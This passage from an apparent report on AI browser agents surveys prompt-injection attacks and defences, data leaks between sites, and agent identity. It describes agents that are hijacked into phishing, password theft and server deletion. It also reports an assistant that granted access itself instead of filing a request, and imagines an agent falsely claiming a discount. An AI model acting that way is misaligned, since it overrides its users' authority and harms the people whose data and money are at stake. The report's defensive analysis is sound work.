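| ChatGPT Atlas, standard mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
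| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

For the last column, the researchers simply asked the agent to do what the page instructed. This tests the agent's willingness to comply, and a refusal doesn't show that it would resist a more sophisticated attempt.

In Atlas's Agent Mode, the researchers demonstrated that a page could steal the contents of a frame inside it, and that a frame could steal the contents of the page around it. The second attack is more worrying because an advertisement on a webmail page is in the frame's position. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet all met the conditions for the same attack, but the researchers had no working injection for them. They argue that in all four products, the separation between sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

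Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read passwords that the screen showed only as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own JavaScript in any page, and on the study's website Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution against using Claude for Chrome for that reason. Firefox's agent, by contrast, received only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. That is much safer, but an agent so limited could not book a room.

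The researchers gave every company more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers called thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection. That objection concerns how easily an attacker could get the agent to obey, and does not address what a hijacked Atlas could reach. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied by publication, although a later University of Washington news release says Perplexity also declined the report.

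By August, the security company Zenity had used injections in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts to hijack agents in five products, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026). Zenity made the Claude extension send phishing emails, Comet reveal the contents of a password manager, and Gemini in Chrome delete cloud servers. Gemini was the hardest to attack, and Google was the only one of the five companies to fix every reported flaw. The others said that they could not reproduce some of the flaws, already knew about them or did not think them worth fixing. Zenity's conference demonstration shows that these attacks are possible, but it does not measure how often they happen. OpenAI, meanwhile, is retiring its Atlas browser.

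### SOPBench

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOPBench, a benchmark released in June to measure how often data crosses between sites.

In each attack test, the agent first does an ordinary task on a page that contains private data, such as an inbox or an airline account. It then does another ordinary task, such as posting a comment, on a page from a different origin, where an attacker has planted an instruction to reveal the private data. The run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the targeted data into the second page. The tests pair ten kinds of source page with five kinds of destination, for 50 pairings. Most of the pages are synthetic, so the tests put no real person's data at risk.

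Wang and colleagues ran each pairing three times on commercial browsers, which they had to operate by hand. Across all pairings, ChatGPT Atlas on GPT-5.5 leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, or 66%. Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comet had refused the Washington researchers' simple test a few months earlier, so they were right to warn against reading too much into a refusal.

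Atlas leaked the data most often on imitations of Google Forms, in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 12 of 30 on imitations of GitHub, a site where programmers discuss code. One possible reason is that forms are supposed to request information, so a request for too much looks normal. If so, booking agents are also at risk, because a hotel's checkout page is a form.

An attack's success also depends heavily on its wording. On the open-source browser BrowserOS running GPT-5.4, success rates for hand-written injections ranged from 3% for one pairing to 100% for others. After a second AI system refined the wording over repeated attempts, the lowest rate rose to 31%.

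These rates apply to agents that have just handled private data and then encounter a hostile page, so they don't measure how often ordinary users lose data.

Wang and colleagues also tested transfers with no attacker, which they call passive violations. They placed a page with private data in a frame on another site, then asked BrowserOS to summarise the whole page and put the summary in a text box. BrowserOS copied private data to the other site in every run. The researchers saw passive violations only with embedded frames, not when the agent visited clean pages one after another. Some users might consider the transfer authorised, because they had asked for a summary of everything on the page.

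### SOPGuard

In January, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), a security firm's post, had already recommended extending the same-origin policy to AI agents. Wang and colleagues' defence, SOPGuard, does this with labels:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the data with the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something from that data, such as a summary or an average, the result inherits the labels of everything that went into it.
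3. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
4. If any label differs, it pauses the action and asks the user to approve or deny it.

If $J$ is the set of earlier items that went into a new piece of text, and $O_j$ is the set of labels on item $j$, then the text gets the labels

$$O = \bigcup_{j \in J} O_j.$$

Finding $J$ is the difficult part. A cautious system could assume that the agent used everything it had ever read, but it would then interrupt the user constantly. SOPGuard instead prompts the model to list the items it used. Wang and colleagues scored each answer by dividing the number of labels it shared with the correct set by the number of distinct labels in the two sets combined. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 averaged at least 0.955 out of 1 when the data came from two to ten sites, and a weaker model scored lower.

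With SOPGuard installed, BrowserOS had no violations on the benchmark. It completed tasks about as well as before but took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the extra model calls increased API costs. Attacks designed to confuse the labelling raised the violation rate only slightly, though the researchers accept that more effective attacks may exist.

SOPGuard's perfect score is partly due to how the benchmark counts violations. SOPGuard asks the user to approve transfers that would otherwise happen automatically, and the benchmark doesn't count an approved transfer as a violation. It doesn't measure whether real users would refuse bad transfers, and in Anthropic's planted-command experiment only 13.6% of people refused. The pop-up identifies the two sites, but a user who approves a transfer from a calendar to a hotel may not realise that the text mentions chemotherapy.

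Booking a hotel also requires data to cross between sites. System C might send the guest's details from an email account to the hotel, which would trigger the question even when nothing was wrong. System D has nobody to ask, so its developer would have to decide in advance which data may go where, for instance by allowing the guest's name to go from the calendar to the hotel and blocking everything else.

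### How often hijacking succeeds

The broadest recent evidence comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, NIST's AI centre (CAISI) and several AI companies. Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, in 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and computer use. Of the attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded, and CAISI reports that at least one attack worked against every model.

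A 3.2% success rate, or about one success in every 31 attempts, is reassuring if an attacker gets only one try, but not if attackers can practise. The figure is also an average across scenarios, models and attackers of different skill, so it isn't the rate for any particular product.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports on an earlier competition that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models in 2025. More than 60,000 of the attacks succeeded, or about 3.3%. The two competitions used different tasks and counted different things as a success, so their percentages don't show that models failed to improve in between.

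NIST's widely quoted figures of 11% and 81% are older still. They come from experiments published in January 2025 on an agent that used a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from October 2024. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and a new one developed for the test succeeded 81% of the time. Both numbers are out of date as measurements of current products, but the reason they differ is still relevant: a model that resists known attacks may fail against new ones. CAISI concluded that evaluations have to adapt.

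Gray Swan has since made its competition a recurring event, with rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. Developers now use it in their reports on new models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes it as a test of injections that try to cause irreversible harm, including leaked data, destroyed data and unintended payments. The report also announces a three-week public challenge against complete commercial agents. This challenge should be more informative for web agents, because the scaffolding around a model can prevent an attack or make it worse.

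### A hundred hostile pages

Small risks add up when an agent reads a lot. If each hostile page has probability $p$ of hijacking the agent, and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one hijacking in $n$ encounters is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With an illustrative $p$ of 1% and 100 hostile pages, this probability is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If better training reduced $p$ to 0.1%, the probability would fall to about 10%.

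If one page in 1,000 is hostile and a task involves 40 pages, one person would have to run about 2,500 tasks to meet 100 hostile pages, and may never run that many. If a company's 10,000 users each run one such task, its agent will meet about 400 hostile pages. If each of those pages has a 1% chance of hijacking the agent, the company should expect about four hijackings.

The 63% figure assumes that the encounters are independent, and often they won't be. An attacker may put the same text on all 100 pages. In the extreme case, the text has a 1% chance of working on this model, and if it works once, it works every time. The chance of any hijacking is then 1%, but there would be 100 of them. The expected number of hijackings is still one, as it is when the encounters are independent. A single user is better off with the 1% risk than the 63% risk, but identical text could be disastrous for a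 company whose customers all use the same model.

Attackers also learn, so $p$ can rise. In one SOPBench pairing, automatic refinement raised the attack success rate from 42% to 84%. Attackers choose where to put their text, and a page about cancelling expensive bookings is a better target than a random page.

In work listed by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues found in July 2026 that attacks that inject text into an agent's memory files can succeed in later sessions as well as the current one. If an agent saved a malicious page's instructions to memory on Monday, it could follow them in every task that week.

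### What each defence guarantees

Some defences make hijacking less likely, while others limit what a hijacked agent can do.

| Defence | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to ignore injections | Nothing, though it lowers the success rate | Work for the model's developer, but no interruptions for the user |
| Filters that look for injections | Nothing | False alarms, missed attacks or both |
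| Separating sites with SOPGuard | Data crosses between sites only with approval, if the labels are right | Up to 6% more time, extra model calls and interruptions |
| Masking untrusted content | Hidden text cannot give the agent orders, if the site is honest and the labels are right | 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost of a task, and someone has to label the site |
| Chrome's architecture | Frames from unrelated sites stay hidden, if Chrome judges relevance correctly | A second model has to check every action |
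| Planning one page element at a time | Text in one element cannot direct an action on another | Disrupts 3.7% of tasks and adds delay |

**Training** is worthwhile because it works on every page and reduces $p$, but it can't provide certainty. OpenAI, as quoted by Iqbal, considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Nikolić and colleagues design for the worst case by assuming that an attacker completely controls the output of any model that reads the attacker's text.

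Filters have to balance missed attacks against false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested five filters on 100 hostile and 100 clean pages for each kind of destination. One of them, WebSentinel, missed at most 1% of the hostile pages but flagged 6% to 44% of the clean ones. Another, BrowseSafe, usually raised fewer false alarms but missed 41% to 64% of the attacks. If a filter flagged 30% of clean pages, system B would get about 12 false alarms while reading 40 harmless pages for a report, and its developer would soon be tempted to switch the filter off.

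Nikolić and colleagues use **masking**, which replaces the untrusted parts of a page with labelled boxes before the agent sees them. On a hotel site, the agent would see the booking button and a box marked "review". If it needs to know whether a guest complained about noise, it asks a second model, which reads the review but may return only a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. None of these formats can carry an instruction to visit another site. Agents completed 100 tasks on ten purpose-built sites about as well with masking as without it, and none of the attacks in a separate security test succeeded. On GitLab, a real software site, some tasks needed free text from untrusted parts of the page, so the researchers let the second model return it if the user approved.

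Nikolić and colleagues treat listings on Booking.com as untrusted because outside sellers write them. A dishonest seller could make the second model answer "yes" when the agent asks whether a nonrefundable room is refundable. Masking would block the seller's instructions but not the false answer, because the answer has the right form. Masking also assumes that the site's owner is honest, so it doesn't protect against the fake Walmart.

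Masking also depends on good labels. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 infer them from the structure of pages with all the text removed. The model found every kind of untrusted element on Reddit but missed about 7% of them on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. Iqbal notes that just one mislabelled element raised the success rate of attacks from zero to 6%.

Chrome's architecture, which Google described in December 2025, combines two protections. A second model that never reads web content checks each action the agent proposes. "Agent Origin Sets" then restrict the agent to sites relevant to the task and keep it from seeing frames from other sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner find it unclear how Chrome decides what is relevant, or whether a hostile page could influence the decision. In their tests, Gemini did read a frame from another site.

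Iqbal also points out that when an advertiser's script writes text directly into a hotel's page, the browser treats the text as the hotel's own. Hiding frames would not hide this text. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard method of attribution assigned 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself.

Iqbal's alternative is to plan one element at a time. The model decides what to do with each button, link or paragraph without seeing the text of any other. Ordinary software then rejects any action that the element cannot perform, and asks the user before acting on third-party content. Iqbal planted attacks in 1,091 real pages, and 12.8% got through this planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional one. Those that got through could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. The design assumes that the site itself is trustworthy, and it doesn't cover attacks that span several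 pages.

None of the guarantees in the table covers a hotel that lies about its rooms on its own site. The best protection against that may be to restrict the agent's purchases rather than its reading, for example with a $200 card limit or a rule that it may buy only from approved hotels.

### What to record about inputs

Whether a system can change anything outside itself does not determine whether it needs these defences, because an agent that only reads can still pass on a lie or leak data through the addresses it opens. A definition that is meant to guide protection needs to record:

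- who can write text that reaches the model, including reviewers, advertisers and people who send the user email
- whether the agent may visit any site or only approved ones
- whether the model that reads this text also chooses the actions
- which private data the agent can reach during the same task, and which sites it can send data to
- how long the agent keeps what it has read, and whether it keeps a record of the source

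Naming the source of a system's data is not enough to account for hostile web content. Kim and colleagues' scale of input trust has a middle level for data from predefined sources, but even a travel site that a developer carefully chose contains reviews that anyone with an account can write.

System D starts from a calendar entry, and on many calendars anyone who knows the user's email address can send an invitation. A stranger could therefore write the first thing D reads, before it books a hotel with a stored card and nobody watching. A developer could easily miss this if D books through one hotel company's API, because D then appears to read only trusted data.

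## Identity and conduct on other people's websites

A site operator may not know that a visitor is an AI agent. When system C opens a hotel's site in its user's own browser, the hotel's server receives a request from the user's home network with the user's login attached. When system D visits from a company's server, the request comes from a data centre. Neither request has to include any sign that an AI model chose to send it.

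A website's operator could treat the sender of a request as an ordinary visitor, as the user's delegate, or as a bot, which is any program that makes requests automatically. A visitor can see the public pages. A delegate can use the user's account, within the limits of what the user wanted. A bot gets whatever access the operator allows programs to have, which may be none. A web agent fits all three descriptions. It is as automated as a search engine's crawler, which collects pages in bulk, but it visits because one person asked it to, and it may be about to spend that person's money on a hotel room.

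### How websites recognise automated traffic

Most methods of identifying the software that visits a website are older than AI agents. A request normally includes a User-Agent string, a short text that identifies the browser and operating system. An honest operator puts the crawler's name there, but the sender writes the string, so any program can copy Chrome's.

An operator can also compare a request's network address with a list the agent's developer has published. An address is harder to fake than a name, because the website sends its reply there. The comparison works for agents whose browsers run on the developer's servers, but not for C, whose requests come from the user's home.

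In a robots.txt file, by contrast, the operator lists the parts of the site that crawlers should stay out of. The file doesn't identify bots, and it has an effect only if a crawler fetches it and complies voluntarily. Many crawlers don't comply, and Kang and colleagues cite several studies that found widespread violations by AI companies' bots. The file is also a poor guide to what an operator wants from agents, since, as Staufer and colleagues point out, it was designed for crawlers. A hotel that barred crawlers from its booking pages years ago may only have wanted to keep those pages out of search results, and it might welcome an agent booking a room for a customer.

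CAPTCHAs are puzzles that are supposed to be easy for people and hard for programs. They also annoy human customers, and passing one proves little about what happens next. If C gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, its user can solve it and hand the browser back to C.

Some websites block bots or send them misleading content. Kang and colleagues report that only 2% of the 10,000 most popular sites use active blocking. Misleading content might be a reasonable defense against a crawler that copies articles, but a false room price sent to a booking agent reaches the customer.

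### What developers disclosed

The AI Agent Index recorded what the developers of its 30 products had published about these matters by the end of 2025.

| What the documentation shows | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Stable User-Agent strings and address ranges that websites can check | 7 |
| Chrome-like User-Agent strings and home or local addresses | 6 |
| Cryptographic signatures on requests | 1 |
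| A statement that the company's crawlers respect robots.txt | 6 |
| No clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or methods of web access | 16 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the product is AI | 21 |

The last two rows count missing documentation, so they don't show that 21 products deceive anyone. Disclosure here includes informing the people who use an agent or receive its messages, as well as websites. Companies that sell agents to businesses generally leave it to their customers to inform these people.

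A Chrome-like user-agent string isn't necessarily a disguise either. If an agent operates an ordinary copy of Chrome on the user's computer, the string correctly identifies the browser but doesn't show who is clicking. Browser Use is a clearer case of disguise, because it is marketed as bypassing anti-bot systems and browsing "like a human". A hotel's server might not be able to tell the two agents apart.

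The six statements about robots.txt apply only to the companies' crawlers. Staufer and colleagues found that agents carrying out a user's task often ignore the file. A company can therefore obey robots.txt when it gathers pages in bulk but ignore it when a user asks for one of the same pages.

More recent evidence comes from agents' traffic rather than their documentation. Kang and colleagues tested six agents, including three from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google running on 2026 models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Every request from these three was labeled as coming from "headless" Chrome, which runs without a visible window. People rarely browse that way, so website operators could tell that the traffic was automated, but the label didn't show which company's agent had arrived or whom it was acting for. The test doesn't update the Index's counts, because it covered only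 those six agents and measured something else.

### Signed requests

The one product in the Index that signed its requests was ChatGPT Agent. It uses a published standard called HTTP Message Signatures, which relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. For a visit to a hotel's site, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The developer creates the two keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other.
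2. Before a request leaves, the developer's software selects the parts to protect, such as the address of the site and the time, and combines them into a message $m$.
3. It computes a signature from the message and the private key, $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, m)$, and attaches this to the request along with a note of which key it used.
4. The hotel's server rebuilds $m$ from the request it received, looks up the public key and runs $\mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, m, \sigma)$.
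5. If the check succeeds, the server applies the hotel's own rules for that developer's agents. It may let the agent in, slow it down or refuse it.

A successful check shows that whoever signed the request had the developer's private key, and that nobody altered the protected parts on the way. This is much better evidence than a User-Agent string, which anyone can type, as long as the developer keeps the key secret. The hotel should also check when the request was signed, or somebody could record it and send it again later.

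A signature alone doesn't show which user sent the agent, what that user wanted, or whether the agent is behaving properly. If a prompt injection in a review causes ChatGPT Agent to book six rooms, all of its requests will still carry valid signatures. An unsigned request could come from a person, from an agent whose developer doesn't sign requests, or from an agent whose developer prefers not to identify it.

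Signing also works better for agents that run on the provider's machines. ChatGPT Agent's browser runs on a hosted virtual computer, so OpenAI can keep the private key on machines it controls. An agent in the user's browser would need a key on the user's computer, where the user or a malicious program might copy it. Systems like C are therefore the hardest to identify by signature as well as by address, even though they are the ones with access to the user's accounts.

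### Recognising agents by their traces

If developers don't identify their agents, website operators can try to do so themselves. Kang and colleagues built a test website to find out how much operators can learn from a visit. They gave six agents (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) the same prompt 30 times each, telling them to visit seven pages in order and do one short task on each. Human visitors and three traditional crawlers followed the same instructions for comparison.

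The researchers recorded the timing and technical headers of requests, how each visitor set up its encrypted connection, and the mouse movements, scrolling and key presses within each page. They gave this data to a decision tree, a simple classifier that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions.

Each agent behaved differently. Claude was fast and consistent from one run to the next. Gemini was slow but steady, and ChatGPT worked in short bursts with long pauses. In 89% of Browser Use's requests, the headers contained combinations that no real browser would send. Skyvern's headers looked almost human, but it filled in forms with practically no keystrokes because its software inserts text directly into the fields.

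With all four kinds of evidence, the classifier identified the type of visitor with 100% accuracy. After only three requests, its F1 score was above 60%. This score combines precision $P$, the share of its identifications that were right, with recall $R$, the share of each type's visits that it recognised:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

An operator who wants to refuse an agent before it has read the prices needs the early result, which is much weaker.

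The 100% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers gave every agent the same task on a single website, which they owned. They acknowledge that timing may vary with the task or site, and that a page's content affects behaviour on it. Thirty runs per agent is also a small sample. Even if all 30 had been new to the classifier and it had made no mistakes, the result would still be compatible with an error rate of nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Real websites also receive visits from agents that no study has included.

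It is also unclear what some of the signals identify. One of the best signals is the order in which a visitor offers encryption methods, which the researchers think reflects the machine that the agent runs on. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had very similar network traces, and the researchers suggest that shared infrastructure may be the reason. At least for Claude, a simpler explanation is that customers run the browser themselves when they use Anthropic's computer use tool, so the traces may partly reflect the researchers' own set-up. A hotel that used this data to recognise Claude might therefore be recognising the university laboratory's set-up instead.

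Even small error rates in detecting agents would cost a shop sales. Suppose 100 of 10,000 visits come from agents, and a classifier catches all of them but also flags 1% of human visits. It would flag 99 human visits along with the 100 agent visits, so blocking everything it flagged would turn away nearly as many human customers as agents.

Detecting agents by their behavior also reduces human visitors' privacy. An operator has to record everyone's mouse movements and typing to find the agents, and these records can identify people. Kang and colleagues cite research on 150,000 users in which people lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within a minute of starting to browse. Signatures don't require these records, which is a good reason for operators to prefer agents that identify themselves.

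### The argument from delegation

Perplexity's reason for letting user-driven agents ignore robots.txt, as Staufer and colleagues quote it, is that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch something for a user. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The user may visit the site and do the task there.
2. The user may have someone or something else do it instead.
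3. The agent does only what the user asked.
4. The agent should therefore get the access that the user would have had.

A website operator can argue that a user's permission to visit the site comes with conditions. A hotel publishes its rates for people who might want a room, and that doesn't commit it to serving a program that reads every rate for every night. Account holders have usually also accepted terms of use, which may exclude automated access.

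Defenders of agents can answer that every visitor uses software. A screen reader also takes a page apart and presents it in another form, and blind customers aren't expected to get special permission to use one. Some people will use agents for accessibility too, particularly on sites whose buttons lack proper labels, and a ban on all automated access could exclude them.

This is a good answer for one user working at roughly a human pace, but it is weaker when many people use agents. If 10,000 people each send system B to read 40 pages, hotels must serve 400,000 pages, many of which no person will see. But an operator can limit how many pages any visitor loads per minute without knowing whether the visitor is human, so heavy traffic is a better argument for rate limits than for excluding agents.

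Some permissions are personal, so the user can't delegate them to an agent. A patient can't send a friend to a medical consultation in their place, and a loyalty scheme may allow only the member to spend points. Where delegation is legitimate, the law has mostly dealt with human representatives, such as estate agents. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* describes how, in disputes over their work, the evidence about a transaction is compared with the relevant laws and policies. An agent that logs in with its user's password leaves very little such evidence, because the records show only the user.

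The obvious remedy is to give the agent its own identity. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends this for agents inside companies. When an agent works for one person, each request should carry both the agent's identity and the person's, and the agent should be able to do only what both are allowed to do. Thakker rules out letting the agent use the person's login, because the agent then gets all of that person's access and nobody can tell their actions apart.

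Inside a company, one organisation sets both sets of permissions. On the web, the site operator has a say as well:

$$\text{allowed actions} = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{site}},$$

where $P_{\text{site}}$ is what the operator accepts from agents. Suppose a guest may make and cancel bookings, the guest has authorised the agent only to make them, and the hotel accepts agents' bookings only for refundable rooms. The agent may then book a refundable room and do nothing else. In these terms, the argument from delegation is a claim about $P_{\text{site}}$. It implies that an operator shouldn't forbid an agent anything that it would permit the agent's user.

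The premise that **the agent does only what the user asked** is a factual claim, and it is often false. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, four of the six agents left out the last task in all 30 runs, although the prompt had listed it. Agents also do more than the user asked. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by a developer, describes a test of an office assistant that was supposed to file requests for access. When a tester mentioned that the person in charge was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. An agent controlled by a prompt injection follows instructions from someone other than the user.

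Businesses deal with human assistants even though they make mistakes, which is some reason not to demand perfection from agents. But a hotel can telephone a human assistant to ask whether a booking for six rooms was a mistake. It can also expect one assistant's misunderstanding to affect one booking, whereas thousands of copies of an agent may misread the same page in the same way.

Even if all three premises were true, they would support only a user's right to send an agent, and that right doesn't include a right to have the agent pass for a person. The comparison with a human assistant doesn't help much here, because an assistant who phones a hotel will normally say whom the room is for, but one who uses the employer's computer and account announces nothing.

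### Why honest agents may lose out

Developers have a legitimate reason to hesitate to identify their agents, because identified agents are easy to block. A travel site may earn money from advertisements, sponsored search results, and extras such as insurance. An agent that reads only the price and the cancellation terms is worth less to that site than a person who browses it. To protect this income, the operator might block all identified agents or allow only its own.

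A simple model shows the effect on developers. Let $q$ be the chance that a site blocks an identified agent, $d$ the chance that it detects and blocks one that hasn't identified itself, $V$ the value of completing the task, and $L$ the developer's extra loss on being caught, for instance through a lawsuit or bad publicity. Identification pays only if

$$(1-q)V > (1-d)V - dL, \quad \text{which means} \quad q < d\left(1 + \frac{L}{V}\right).$$

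If sites block 60% of agents that identify themselves and catch 20% of those that don't, an agent does better by identifying itself only when the loss from being caught is more than twice the value of the task. Sites that block every identified agent therefore encourage agents to hide what they are.

Operators can fairly answer that they pay for their websites and that a business is generally under no obligation to serve every program. A hotel selling its own rooms has little reason to refuse an agent that brings a customer, so the conflict is mostly with sites that make money from visitors' attention. But users lose out if the sites that list most of the hotels can stop agents from comparing prices. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would be easier to accept if it also guaranteed identified agents some minimum access, such as reading public prices at a modest rate.

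### Amazon and Perplexity

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity involves nearly all of these arguments. The Index, which covers information up to the end of 2025, records that Amazon threatened legal action over Perplexity's Comet because the browser did not identify itself as an agent.

Perplexity publishes User-Agent strings for its crawler and for a second program that fetches pages when users ask for them. But Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, documented undeclared crawlers that used generic identification to get around blocks. That finding damages Perplexity's general claim to be open about its traffic, but it concerns how pages are collected and is not evidence about what Comet does when a customer asks it to buy something.

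For a purchase on Amazon, the premise that the user may visit the site is the easiest to accept, since the customer has an account and could place the order by hand. The premise that Comet does only what its user asked is much weaker, because researchers have often hijacked it and in one test it paid a fake shop. Perplexity could say that the risk falls on the customer, who chose to use Comet. Amazon could answer that it has to handle the returns, disputed payments and complaints, and that it can't investigate a strange order properly without knowing that software placed it.

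The complaint about identification doesn't contradict any of the three premises. Amazon could accept that customers may shop through an agent and still insist on knowing when they do, since it would otherwise have trouble tracing mistakes. If Perplexity agreed to identify Comet, Amazon might still block it, and Comet's users would lose their access. Any ruling or settlement would therefore have to deal with access and disclosure separately.

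Comet runs on the user's own machine, so a list of IP addresses can't identify it and a signature would be hard to secure. A label in the User-Agent string would be easy to add and might be enough for a well-known company with a reputation to protect, but it wouldn't help identify agents whose developers are willing to lie.

### NIST's ten tenets

NIST has started to describe what a proper identity for an agent would involve. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out ten principles for companies and consumers. Booth wrote the post, dated 27 October, with two colleagues at NIST and one at the research organisation MITRE. The table applies each point of Biometric Update's condensed summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, to system D.

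| What the tenets require | What it could mean when D books a room |
|---|---|
| An agent has its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for | The hotel's records name D as well as the guest |
| The identity leads back to whoever launched the agent | An investigator can find out who set D up |
| Access is minimal, temporary and revocable | D may make one booking under $200 by midnight, and the user can withdraw the permission |
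| People become involved when the stakes rise | A non-refundable room needs the user's approval |
| What the agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | Ordinary software enforces the $200 limit, whatever the model requests |
| The agent cannot alter the record of its actions, and tampering shows | D can't erase a booking made at the wrong hotel |

The tenets depend on each other. A separate identity would show that D had made a bad booking but wouldn't prevent it, and a spending limit would cap the damage without showing who had caused it. NIST gives the example of the confused deputy problem behind prompt injection, which takes several of the tenets together to stop. These include deterministic access decisions, meaning that the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. A language model can't be relied on to do this, so the decision has to be made outside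 the model.

NIST had explained the need for this in a post on 27 August. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese article about the post, one of NIST's main criticisms was of the practice of giving agents a person's own login. This makes it difficult to establish afterwards who did what, which matters particularly for payments and medical records. As an alternative to constant approval requests, the post described a "flight plan", in which someone approves a task's limits beforehand and software stops the agent if it exceeds them.

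Existing standards can do part of this. The developer's opinion piece in Biometric Update recommends two extensions of OAuth, which lets one app use an account on another. With Token Exchange, an agent acts for a user under its own name, and the service records both identities. With Rich Authorization Requests, the agent can ask for permission to take one specific action instead of general access to the account.

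The piece gives an office example that is easily adapted to hotel booking. When the user confirms, the system records the agent, the user's account, the hotel and the one permitted action, a single booking at the agreed price. The permission expires if unused. If the connection fails and the agent repeats the same request, the hotel returns the original booking number instead of booking a second room. A more expensive room needs a new confirmation. For risky actions, the user should have to confirm with something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint, because the record is worthless if the agent can press "approve" itself.

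All of this assumes that the hotel supports these standards. A browser agent that clicks through pages built for people uses the full login already in the browser instead of asking for limited permission. Limiting its access would require either changing the website or adding browser software that enforces the limits on the user's side.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Biometric Update doesn't assess each one, but other accounts of the work suggest that the clearest gap is in the first step, recognising an agent in consumer settings. @IT reports that the August post left open how to tell people from agents in those settings and described the discussion within FIDO, the industry group behind passkeys, as still at an early stage. Biometric Update reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on identity and co-wrote the tenets, told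 a conference in October that standards are normally much more mature by the time this kind of project begins. As basic requirements, NIST is looking for ways to identify agents, tell them apart from people and establish who delegated what to them.

The project's original scope explains some of this. It began with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's applied cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, that drew more than 600 responses. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project was not aimed at external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages might be. To a hotel, almost every web agent is an external agent from an untrusted source. NIST has since decided to cover consumer uses, and plans to test the tenets with commercial products and publish a practice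 guide.

Even a good identity system would have trouble with some features of agents. John Fiske, who chairs a discussion group on identity risk at the Kantara Initiative, an industry body, lists several in Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. An agent may exist for a few seconds, and anyone who runs it can make thousands of copies. Its abilities can grow while its permissions and reputation stay the same, which the group calls "identity drift". A hotel that trusted an agent when it could only read prices might still trust it after an update lets it pay. Fiske considers agents posing as human users one of the biggest risks.

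If every copy of an agent signs with the same key, a hotel that has trouble with one user's copy can only block them all. Giving each user's agent a separate identity would fix this, but websites could track the user from site to site if that identity stayed the same everywhere. People can look up a room price without giving a name, and they should still be able to when they send an agent. While the agent is only reading, the hotel could manage with the developer's name and a temporary reference number that the developer can trace, but it needs the guest's name when the agent books a room.

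## Actions the user or operator did not authorise

A hotel may know that system D made a booking, and for which guest, but not whether the guest wanted it. That depends on D's authorised scope, which is the set of actions its user and operator have permitted for the task, expressly or by clear implication. The operator is whoever runs the agent, not whoever runs the website.

Users don't spell out every action they permit. A user who asks D to book a room has clearly agreed to give the hotel a name, but hasn't clearly agreed to join its loyalty scheme. Having access to information is also not the same as having permission to use it. D can read every entry in the user's calendar, but a request to book a room doesn't authorise it to use whatever it finds there.

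Suppose the user asks D for any refundable room under $200 on a particular night. The booking could go wrong in four ways:

1. D makes an honest mistake within its scope. It confuses two hotels with similar names and books the worse one, which is also refundable and under $200.
2. D acts on a reasonable reading of a vague request. The user didn't mention tax, and D books a $189 room that costs $212 with tax.
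3. An attacker induces the action. Instructions hidden in a guest's review lead D to book six rooms.
4. D departs from its scope although nobody instructed it to. It finds no refundable room under $200, so it takes a former employer's discount code from an old calendar entry and confirms on the hotel's form that the guest still works there.

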